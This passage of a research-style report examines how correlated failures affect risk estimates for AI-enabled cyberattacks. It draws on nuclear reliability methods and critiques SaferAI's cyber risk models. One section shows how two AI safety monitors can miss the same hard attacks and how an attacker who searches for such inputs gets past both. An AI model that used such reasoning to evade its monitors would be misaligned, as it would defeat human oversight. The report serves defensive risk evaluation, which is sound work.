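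Results from prepared states also help explain why full runs fail. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents on long security tasks reuse something they obtained earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared bad at reuse, but in most of its failures it had never reached the state it was supposed to reuse. Its marginal probability of completing that step was low, but its probability conditional on reaching the required state may have been much higher. If a human attacker completed the early steps and handed over to the model, the marginal probability would understate the risk.

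### When every run fails

Sometimes an agent fails every run at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked what such a record implies for an attacker who can keep trying. They used results from Phuong and colleagues, who found that two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They then calculated the maximum number of attempts an agent could make with the record still supporting, at 97.5% confidence, a completion probability of at most 1%. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt.

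| What happens after a failure | What the agent needs to finish | Attempts supported |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the beginning (full reset) | Four successes in a row | 169 |
| It keeps the milestones it has passed | Any four successes | 10 |

Both figures start from the highest success rate compatible with the record. If each milestone had a success probability p, all 40 runs would fail with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. This equals 2.5%, the allowed error, when p is about 0.088. Under full reset, four successes in a row can begin at any of the first B − 3 of B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)p⁴. This bound stays below 1% up to B = 169. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised the limit to 185 with a computer-assisted proof.

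If the agent keeps its progress, the chance of finishing is the chance of at least four successes in B attempts, which is 0.8% for ten attempts and exceeds 1% for eleven. When success is rare and the number of attempts is large, doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress. An attacker who has stolen a password can often keep it after failing at the next step, but detection may force a fresh start. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of failure is realistic before estimating risk from the success rates of individual steps.

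These results require that, after every possible history, the agent's chance of success at the next milestone is no higher than the rate measured from the prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a hidden variable to show that a limit on the average isn't enough. Suppose that both steps of an attack succeed whenever a hidden condition holds and fail otherwise, and that the condition holds with probability r. Testers who start from a fresh case each time will measure a success rate of r at each step. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of r², but the attack succeeds with probability r.

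For example, the hidden condition might be an old software flaw that 10% of targets still have. Multiplying the measured success rates for the two steps predicts that 1% of attacks succeed, but 10% do. If step 1 succeeds, the target must have the flaw, so step 2 succeeds 100% of the time rather than the 10% that the testers measured. The 10% success rate for the whole attack is the highest that Fréchet's inequality allows, and it can occur even if the agent doesn't learn or carry any state between steps.

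Most of the reassurance from the record of 40 failures depends on the condition on histories. If that condition holds, the probability of completing all four milestones in a single pass is at most 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Without it, only Fréchet's upper limit applies, and even that requires prepared states that aren't harder than the real ones. The 40 failures then give an upper limit of 8.8%, almost 1,500 times as high. Forty failed runs of the complete task would give the same limit, so splitting the task into milestones no longer provides any statistical advantage.

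Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the milestone tests can't check this condition. It can fail if attempts share a hidden cause or if the agent improves with practice. They also assume that an agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, but the experiments by Højmark and colleagues give good reason to doubt this.

Evaluators can reduce the danger from hidden differences between targets by varying the targets in their tests. In the software flaw example, 40 runs against one simulated target have a 90% chance of all failing, because that target probably lacks the flaw. If each run uses a different target, the chance of 40 failures falls to about 1.5%.

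## How reliability engineering handles dependent failures

Nuclear safety engineers have long had to deal with hidden shared causes like the software flaw in the last example. A nuclear plant has backup equipment, such as two pumps that can each cool the reactor, and a fault tree places their failures under an AND gate. Multiplying the two failure probabilities underestimates the chance of losing both pumps if one cause can disable both. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned cables belonging to several safety systems that were meant to back each other up.

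### One event in two branches

Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) warn in the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that if the inputs to an AND gate are dependent, the probability of its output may be much higher than the product of the input probabilities. One of their example trees shows how this can happen even when all the basic failures are independent.

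Suppose an unwanted outcome requires two events, E₁ and E₂. E₁ occurs if any of three components, A, B or C, fails. E₂ occurs if C fails, or if A and B both fail. If each component fails independently with probability 0.01, E₁ has a probability of about 0.030 and E₂ of about 0.010. Their product is 0.0003, but a failure of C causes both events, and therefore the outcome, by itself. The true probability is about 0.010, or 34 times the product.

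Engineers avoid this error by rewriting the tree as a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the outcome. This tree has two: C alone, and A with B.

The same method works for a harm path. Suppose one stolen administrator account lets an attacker both enter a network and delete its backups. An analyst who treats entry and deletion as separate steps has to estimate how strongly they depend on each other. If the analyst instead models the theft of the account as one event that feeds both steps, the tree already includes that dependence.

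### The beta factor

Analysts can't list every shared cause. Two pumps might have the same manufacturing defect, or the same crew might have serviced both incorrectly. The beta-factor method, which Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s, represents all such causes with one number. If each component fails with probability Q, a share β (beta) of that probability comes from causes that disable every component in the group. The rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For two components,

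P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, shared causes contribute 0.001 and separate failures contribute 0.009², or 0.000081. The probability that both fail is about 0.00108, compared with 0.0001 if the failures were independent. When failures are this rare, β is almost the same as the correlation between them, which is 0.099 here.

| Components that must all fail | Independent | β = 0.1 |
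|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100 |

If the pumps fail independently, each extra pump makes total failure 100 times less likely. With β = 0.1, a third pump lowers that probability by only about 7%, and a fourth makes almost no difference.

The method tends to overestimate the probability that every component in a larger group fails, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables all of them. *Guidelines on Modeling Common-Cause Failures in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, which Ali Mosleh, Dale Rasmuson and Fred Marshall wrote for the NRC in 1998, covers models in which a shared cause can disable only some components. For example, if only half of the shared causes that disable two pumps also disable the third, all three fail with a probability of about 0.0005 instead of 0.001.

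Engineers put known shared causes, such as a common power supply, directly into the fault tree and use β for those they can't name. The right β therefore depends on which causes the tree already includes. If an analyst adds the power supply as a separate event but keeps a β estimated from records that include power failures, the calculation counts those failures twice.

### Successive human errors

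Plant staff can also make errors that depend on each other. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann developed rules for this in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). In one of their examples, a technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment and has a 1% chance of setting it up incorrectly. Half of these mistakes are small. After a small mistake, the technician adjusts the first instrument without suspicion, has a 10% chance of still suspecting nothing at the second and, if so, certainly gets the third wrong too. After a large mistake, the technician has a 10% chance of suspecting nothing at the first instrument and a 1% chance at the second.

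All three instruments are wrong at once about 0.05% of the time. Assuming independence and multiplying their 1% error rates would give 0.0001%, which is 500 times too low.

Analysts rarely know a task in this much detail, so Swain and Guttmann also provided a general rule. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence between two successive actions, based on features such as how close they are in time and place. Each level has a formula for the probability of a second error after a first. In the formulas, P is the second error's base probability, meaning its probability in isolation. The table uses a base probability of 0.01 for both errors.

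| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | With P = 0.01 | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | P | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19P)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + P)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Each formula raises the probability from P by a fixed fraction of the distance to 1: a twentieth for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and a half for high. If both errors have the same overall probability, that fraction equals the correlation between them. Low dependence therefore means a correlation of 0.05, which is weaker than many of the residual correlations between benchmark items described earlier. Yet if each error has a probability of 0.01, even this correlation makes them about six times as likely to occur together as they would be if they were independent.

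The formulas can go wrong when the two errors have different probabilities. Suppose the first error has a probability of 0.01, the second has a base probability of 0.001, and dependence is high. The rule then gives a probability of about 0.005 that both occur. This is impossible if 0.001 is the second error's overall probability, because two errors can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs. The rule is consistent only if dependence raises that overall probability to at least 0.005. An AI evaluator who measures a step's marginal success rate and uses it as the base probability P could therefore get an impossible answer.

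The fractions have little evidence behind them. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook gave no documented technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Swain and Guttmann chose them partly because the results looked believable. They had earlier tried placing low dependence a quarter of the way from P to 1, but thought this made the jump from zero to low dependence too large.

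Yang and Park tried to estimate the fractions from students who operated a simulated reactor during startup. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100% of the way from P to 1, far above the 5% for low dependence. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 students, one or two of whom failed both actions.

The estimates also depend heavily on the base probability, which Yang and Park set at 0.001 for every action. Students failed one of the actions about 33% of the time overall, and 53% of the time after failing a particular earlier one. These rates imply a fraction of 53% with a base of 0.001, but only about 30% with a base of 33%. Differences in skill among the students could explain part of even the 30%, since the experiment doesn't hold ability fixed.

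Newer NRC guidance relies less on general levels of dependence. Analysts first identify how two errors are related and whether they are independent or completely dependent. If they are neither, analysts can make a quick estimate or work out how the first error changes the conditions for the second action. For example, an operator who has misread a gauge starts the next task with a mistaken belief about the plant. Working out these changes is closer to what evaluators would need to do for an agent that carries a wrong conclusion forward in its context.

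Some nuclear analysts also set a minimum probability for an entire sequence of human errors and use it whenever their calculation gives a lower number. They do this because the available methods may miss important causes of dependence.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. They reasoned that if the teams never communicated, the versions should fail independently, and a majority vote among three of them should almost always be right.

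John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, 1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million randomly generated inputs.

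The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight versions failed together. The test statistic was about 100, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 1% level.

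The year before, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model that explains how this can happen without any contact between programmers. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For any particular input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability q(x)². Averaged over all inputs,

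P(both fail) = (average of q)² + variance of q

This is the earlier result for two steps that share an effect, with the input in place of γ. Two versions fail independently on a randomly chosen input only if every input is equally hard.

In Knight and Leveson's data, an average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. On inputs where one version had failed, a second version failed about 1.8% of the time, or roughly 26 times as often. Difficulty must therefore have varied considerably across inputs.

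These counts alone are weak support for Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because varying difficulty could account for almost any excess of joint failures. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found better support in 1990 when they analysed the faults themselves. Different mistakes in different programs sometimes caused failures on the same unusual inputs, so programmers who found the same cases difficult could cause joint failures without making the same mistake.

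Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different development methods. The probability that two versions both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between how hard inputs are for one method and how hard they are for the other. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independence predicts. Deliberately using different methods is therefore more promising than just keeping the teams apart, though the same inputs may still be hard for both methods.

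### Applying these methods to AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes how AI risk modellers can adapt fault trees and similar tools. The rules of probability behind these tools apply to both pumps and AI agents.

Shared causes are harder to find in AI systems, however. An engineer can see from a plant's drawings that two pumps use the same power supply. Developers have no comparable drawings for a language model because its internal structure comes from training rather than a designer. If two models have the same weakness, no one may be able to trace it to a part they share.

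A set of AI safeguards is the closest match to the older work because it is also protective equipment. Two monitors from different companies resemble two of Knight and Leveson's programs, with attacks as the inputs. Suppose 1% of attacks are hard, each monitor independently misses 10% of these, and neither misses any others. Each monitor then misses 0.1% of all attacks. If their misses were independent across all attacks, both would miss the same attack 0.0001% of the time, but in this example both miss it 0.01% of the time.

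Even this figure may be far too low in practice. Knight and Leveson drew their inputs at random, whereas an attacker will look for inputs that work. An attacker who uses only hard inputs gets past both monitors 1% of the time. Safety engineers don't usually have to plan for someone searching for conditions that make every pump fail.

In the rest of a harm path, the events under the AND gate are mostly successes by the attacker or the AI model. The same arithmetic works for successes, but using the same numbers has no clear justification. Engineers estimate β from records of equipment such as pumps and valves, and Swain and Guttmann's levels describe how one operator error leads to another. An evaluator can't learn from either how much a stolen password helps with the next step. The levels also start at zero dependence, so they can't represent a success that trips an alarm and makes the next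 step harder.

The levels could still help an evaluator check how much an estimate depends on assuming independence. If three steps each have a 10% chance of success, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time under independence. Low dependence between neighbouring steps raises this to about 0.2%, and high dependence raises it to about 3%. An evaluator with no data on dependence could report the whole range. If the steps each had a 90% chance of success, the range would be only 73% to 81%, so the evaluator would have less reason to spend time measuring dependence.

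Assuming strong positive dependence isn't always cautious, because it lowers the probability at an OR gate. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate could assume strong dependence within each route and then add the routes' probabilities.

AI evaluators would need failure records like the nuclear industry's to replace assumed values with measured ones. Those records took decades to collect, and a new AI model can differ from its predecessor far more than one pump differs from the next. For many steps, though, repeated runs of one agent from the same state, as described earlier, would give a better estimate than a factor taken from nuclear plants.

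## How published AI risk models treat dependence between steps

AI risk modellers have mostly tried to handle dependence by asking experts for conditional step probabilities, instead of using the beta factors or levels of dependence applied to nuclear plants. If the experts answer as intended, the product of their estimates is the exact probability of the path. SaferAI's nine cyber risk models, published in December 2025, show how much the calculated probability depends on experts answering that way.

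### Nine models of cyberattacks

Each of Murray and colleagues' models covers one kind of attacker, target and method, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. The models calculate annual harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, so the steps are joined by an AND gate, which means they must all succeed.

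As in the first section, experts base each step's probability on the hardest task the attacker's AI system can solve, here from one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities that companies paid people to find.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. The model has ten factors, each estimated at five capability levels, so every expert gave 50 estimates and then revised them after a group discussion. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's step probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average.

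### Conditional on which steps?

Murray and colleagues start from the exact rule for the probability of a harm path, which conditions each step on all earlier steps, but they have experts condition each step only on the one before it. They argue that this gives the same answer because the attack fails if any step fails.

That argument doesn't work in general, because an attack can need every step without meeting either of two conditions that would make the shortcut exact. The first is that no step can succeed unless the one before it did. The second is that earlier steps add no information once the previous step's result is known.

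For example, suppose an AI model of known ability attempts a five-step attack. Steps 1 to 3 share a testlet effect, such as familiarity with the target's software. The effect is favourable half the time, and each of these steps then succeeds with probability 0.9. Otherwise each succeeds with probability 0.3, so the marginal probability is 0.6. Steps 4 and 5 are independent of everything else and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The probability of completing the path is

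½ × (0.9³ + 0.3³) × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0756

whereas multiplying the marginal probabilities gives 0.6³ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0432. The joint-to-product ratio is 1.75.

| What each estimate is conditional on | Probabilities of steps 1, 2 and 3 | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.0432 |
| Success at the previous step | 0.6, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.0675 |
| Success at all earlier steps | 0.6, 0.75, 0.84 | 0.0756 |

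Conditioning on the previous step closes three quarters of the gap here, but only because the related steps are next to each other. If an independent step comes between each related step and the next, the previous result carries no information about the shared effect, and the shortcut gives 0.0432 again. An analyst could avoid this by grouping related steps in the calculation, which doesn't have to follow the order of the attack.

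Some experts seem to have conditioned on more than the formula requires. In the group discussion, some put the chance of the "impact" step, such as encrypting the victim's files, near 100% for the most capable AI systems. They reasoned that an attacker who had completed all the previous steps would usually know the system's layout well. This is the right way to think about the path, but nobody can tell from an expert's number alone whether they did so.

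Repeated tactics make probabilities harder for experts to estimate. An attacker may move between machines several times, and a method that worked once will probably work again. Experts have to combine all these moves into a single probability in their heads, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the estimates worse.

### Shared causes and common parents

SaferAI represents each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from "parent" quantities to the "child" quantities whose probabilities depend on them. A cause that affects several steps can be their common parent. In the five-step path, familiarity with the target's software would be a parent of steps 1 to 3.

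*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the cyber report, contradicts itself about whether the cyber models include common parents. In one passage, the team writes that a common parent could represent an attacker's skill, but that they left common parents and copulas out of the cyber example for simplicity. In a later passage, they write that common parents handle shared causes such as attacker skill. The network in the cyber report fits the first passage. The nodes without parents are the benchmark scores, and there is no separate node for skill or for the target's defences.

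The benchmark scores can act as common parents if the AI system's capability is uncertain, because a higher score tends to raise several step probabilities together. But the main results fix both scores, either at the level of the best systems of October 2025 or at a level where the AI system can do every task, so the scores can't make the step probabilities vary together. If an analyst entered a range of scores instead, the network would treat the two benchmarks as independent unless the analyst also linked them, even though a system that does well on one is likely to do well on the other.

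Each scenario fixes the general type of attacker and target, which removes some of the shared variation, but a good deal remains within each type. Some experts thought that gaining administrator rights depended mainly on how the target had set up its security. The same setup could also affect how easily an attacker gets in and moves around, so several steps would be easier at once against a badly defended business. Other experts distinguished weaker ransomware groups from stronger ones in the same category.

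Preparation is another shared cause without a node that can vary. Some of the models give reconnaissance and tool development a 100% chance of success, because an attack wouldn't start without them. Murray and colleagues point out that the quality of this work still varies. Good preparation can produce both a more convincing phishing email and malware that antivirus software misses. They expect experts to include these benefits in the probabilities of the later steps. This can give each step the right average probability, but the network omits the correlation between a convincing email and hard-to-detect malware unless the experts account for it in their conditional probabilities.

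A missing parent causes errors at OR gates, where the models assume independence. Suppose two alternative techniques each succeed 60% of the time and share the testlet effect from the example. At least one succeeds 75% of the time, but SaferAI's formula would give 84%. On a single path, a missing parent causes no error if every estimate is conditional on all earlier successes.

Dependence between the path and the other factors can cause a similar problem. Murray and colleagues say they don't measure the covariance between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. If there are equal chances of 100 attackers with a 2% success rate and 300 attackers with a 6% success rate, and each attacker makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is 10. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 8.

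### Drawing from one expert at a time

SaferAI combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each repetition, the program picks one expert and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.3. The average probability of both steps happening is then 0.45. If the program picked an expert separately for each step, the average would be 0.36.

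The procedure correlates the experts' estimates, not the steps of an attack. If the experts disagree because they have different views of how well businesses defend themselves, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about a shared cause, so it is correct to multiply first and average afterwards, as with an attacker of unknown ability. But two experts who agree that defences vary widely between businesses may give identical estimates. The simulation then adds no correlation, even though the steps of real attacks are correlated.

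The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been too similar. The eight models that rely on them therefore probably contain less of this correlation than they would with human estimates.

The simulation also draws a value for each step from a separate distribution that represents the expert's own uncertainty. An expert who underestimates one step may well underestimate the others for the same reason, but separate draws don't allow for this.

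### Assuming that hard tasks imply easy ones

When experts judge what an AI system could do in an attack, they must assume that it solves a given benchmark task and every easier one more than nine times in ten, and that it usually fails at harder tasks. Psychometricians call a strict version of this pattern a Guttman scale.

A Guttman scale makes the items as dependent as their difficulties allow. When a system's ability is unknown, its chance of solving every task in a set equals its chance of solving the hardest one, which is the Fréchet upper limit. In IRT terms, discrimination is so high that each task's success rate jumps from 0 to 1 at a particular ability. Local independence then holds trivially, because ability fully determines every result. With the more gradual success curves that analysts usually find, the same pattern would require extreme local dependence.

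The results that SaferAI used don't follow this pattern. On the hardest version of BountyBench, in which an AI system must find the vulnerability itself, OpenAI's Codex CLI solved five tasks. SaferAI had ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To place the system on this scale, Murray and colleagues added the five ranks to get 113, then counted up from the easiest task while the running total of ranks stayed below 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, with up to three tries at each task.

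The model with human estimates had to use the nearest task that the experts had considered. The report ranks the chosen task 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the selection rule should have picked the task ranked 3rd, which would imply a less capable system and probably a lower risk estimate.

Success rates on Cybench also fall more gradually with task difficulty than the assumption implies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of easy tasks, 50% of medium ones and 14% of hard ones.

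Errors in the difficulty ranking could explain part of the mismatch on BountyBench, since a language model produced most of it. Differences in skill probably matter too. In the group discussion, experts thought one task involving a web server might help an attacker gain access more than some harder tasks would. They also doubted that a system's coding ability is a good predictor of how well it negotiates a ransom. One level per benchmark can't describe a system that is unusually good at the first steps of an attack and poor at the last. The resulting error in the path probability could go in either direction.

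Murray and colleagues call their procedure imperfect and think the outdated BountyBench leaderboard led them to underestimate the best AI systems of the time. Those scores are now a year old, and AI systems have improved considerably since. The results labelled "state of the art" therefore no longer describe the current risk, even if the risk models' assumptions are correct.

### What the authors say about their estimates

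In the models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. One limit they mention is that each modelled step either succeeds or fails. An attacker who gets in but leaves traces counts as fully successful, although the traces may make the next steps harder. The models also don't include new defences that targets might adopt in response to AI.

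Murray and colleagues tested their review process by changing three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer can spot an implausible step, but a model can still be wrong about how often the steps succeed together even if all 12 are plausible.

### Two other approaches

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to judge when cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. They see SaferAI's work as a useful demonstration but say that its success-or-failure nodes can leave out partial successes and interactions. In their phishing example, a node can have several states. The node for the AI-driven increase in phishing volume has four, and it may depend on the availability of offensive AI tools and on how well current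 methods detect phishing.

They also want analysts to work backwards from an observed outcome to its likely causes. SaferAI's network doesn't allow this in general, because its experts estimate the probability of each step only for cases where the previous step succeeded. Backward reasoning also requires probabilities for what happens after a step fails.

These extra features require many more estimates. A node with four states and two four-state parents has 16 combinations of parent states. Each combination needs three probabilities, with the fourth fixed by the other three, so the node needs 48 estimates. Jackson and colleagues accept that there may not be enough data for a complex network. Analysts can reduce the number of estimates by leaving out arrows, but each missing arrow is an assumption of independence. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the network's structure against known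 attack sequences and its predictions against new incidents.

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) use a much shorter product in their framework for assessing AI risk. As Murray and colleagues quote it, the formula is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

In this formula, conditioning on the previous event is enough, because nobody can misuse a capability that doesn't exist. The last term covers all the steps of an attack, so someone has to estimate their joint probability directly instead of multiplying a probability for each step.

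Wisakanto and colleagues express likelihood in broad bands that span orders of magnitude. The 1.75-fold error in the five-step path might not change the band. The ten-step path with a moderate shared effect was 27 times as likely as independence implies, so it would move by at least one band. According to Jackson and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adding a Bayesian network to represent dependence between the steps.

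### From one attempt to a hundred

Annual harm depends on many attempts, so suppose attackers try the five-step attack 100 times. As in the earlier example of five attempts, the shared effect can stay the same across attempts or change each time, for example because every target uses different software.

| Shared effect | Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
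| None (all steps independent) | 4.32 | 98.8% | 1% |
| Fixed for the AI model | 7.56 | 70.9% | 47% |
| Redrawn at each attempt | 7.56 | 99.96% | 22% |

The expected number of successes is 100 times the path probability, so it rises from 4.32 to 7.56 in both cases with a shared effect. But if the effect is fixed, the chance of at least one success falls from 98.8% to 70.9%.

These two results are compatible because successes after the first raise the mean but don't affect the chance of at least one success. With a favourable fixed effect, each attempt succeeds 14.6% of the time, so 100 attempts produce about 15 successes on average. With an unfavourable one, each attempt succeeds 0.54% of the time, and all 100 fail 58% of the time. The favourable cases raise the mean a lot but can barely raise the chance of at least one success, which was already close to 100%. The unfavourable cases lower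 that chance considerably.

Whether the shared effect raises or lowers the risk of any harm also depends on the number of attempts. For a single attempt, it raises the chance of success from 4.3% to 7.6%. If the effect stays fixed across attempts, the chance of at least one success is higher than under independence for up to 15 attempts and lower for 16 or more.

The figure an evaluator should use depends on the harm. If each success does about the same damage, as with many ransomware attacks, expected harm is proportional to the mean number of successes. If one success would be a catastrophe, the chance of at least one matters more. If emergency services or insurers could cope with a few successes but not with ten at once, the last column matters most, and the fixed effect is by far the worst case there.

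SaferAI's cyber models report expected annual harm, so they don't need to specify what attempts share, as long as the path probability is right and damage doesn't depend on the same shared cause. But Murray and colleagues also want their method to estimate the chance of at least one incident per year, which does require specifying what attempts share. Their simulation represents uncertainty about the factors, but not how results vary from one attempt to the next. Real attempts can have a lot in common. In a phishing campaign, for example, thousands of targets may receive emails with the same story and malware.

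### Four ways to deal with the dependence

An evaluator could ask experts for fully conditional probabilities, add the shared cause as a parent node, test the whole attack from start to finish, or calculate bounds. For the five-step path, these compare as follows:

| Remedy | Data needed | Result for one attempt (true value 0.0756) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional elicitation | 5 probabilities, each given success at all earlier steps | 0.0756, or 0.058 if experts adjust only halfway | Experts may adjust too little; no information about repeated attempts |
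| Shared parent node | 9 probabilities, covering both states of the shared effect | 0.0756, or 0.058 if experts use 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.3 | Misses any shared cause without a node |
| End-to-end tests | Many complete runs on varied targets | With 8 successes in 100 runs, a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.15 | Tests may differ from real attacks; rare successes need very many runs |
| Bounds | 5 marginal probabilities | Between 0 and 0.4 | Often too wide to guide a decision |

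Conditional elicitation needs no more estimates than multiplying unconditional probabilities, so it is a sensible default for modelling a single attempt. Experts should be told explicitly that all earlier steps have succeeded and what the attacker has gained from them. For steps that an evaluator can test safely, test runs that start from a realistic setup with the earlier steps already completed can replace some of the experts' guesses.

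A shared parent requires more estimates, but it is the only one of the four that lets an analyst calculate the chance of at least one success under different assumptions about repeated attempts, by either fixing the parent's value for the whole year or redrawing it for each target. It also gives correct probabilities at OR gates if the alternatives share no other cause.

End-to-end tests include every dependence that occurs in the test environment, even those nobody has thought of. But with one AI model and a fixed effect, the success rate will approach either 14.6% or 0.54%, not 7.56%. The measured rate is right for that model but may be badly wrong for another. Tests against a single target have the same problem if the effect comes from the target.

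Bounds are most useful when the evaluator knows something about the structure of the path. If the evaluator knows that steps 4 and 5 are independent of the rest, and that whatever links the first three steps helps all of them, the range narrows from 0–0.4 to 0.0432–0.12. An evaluator who would make the same decision at both ends of that range doesn't need to measure the dependence any further.
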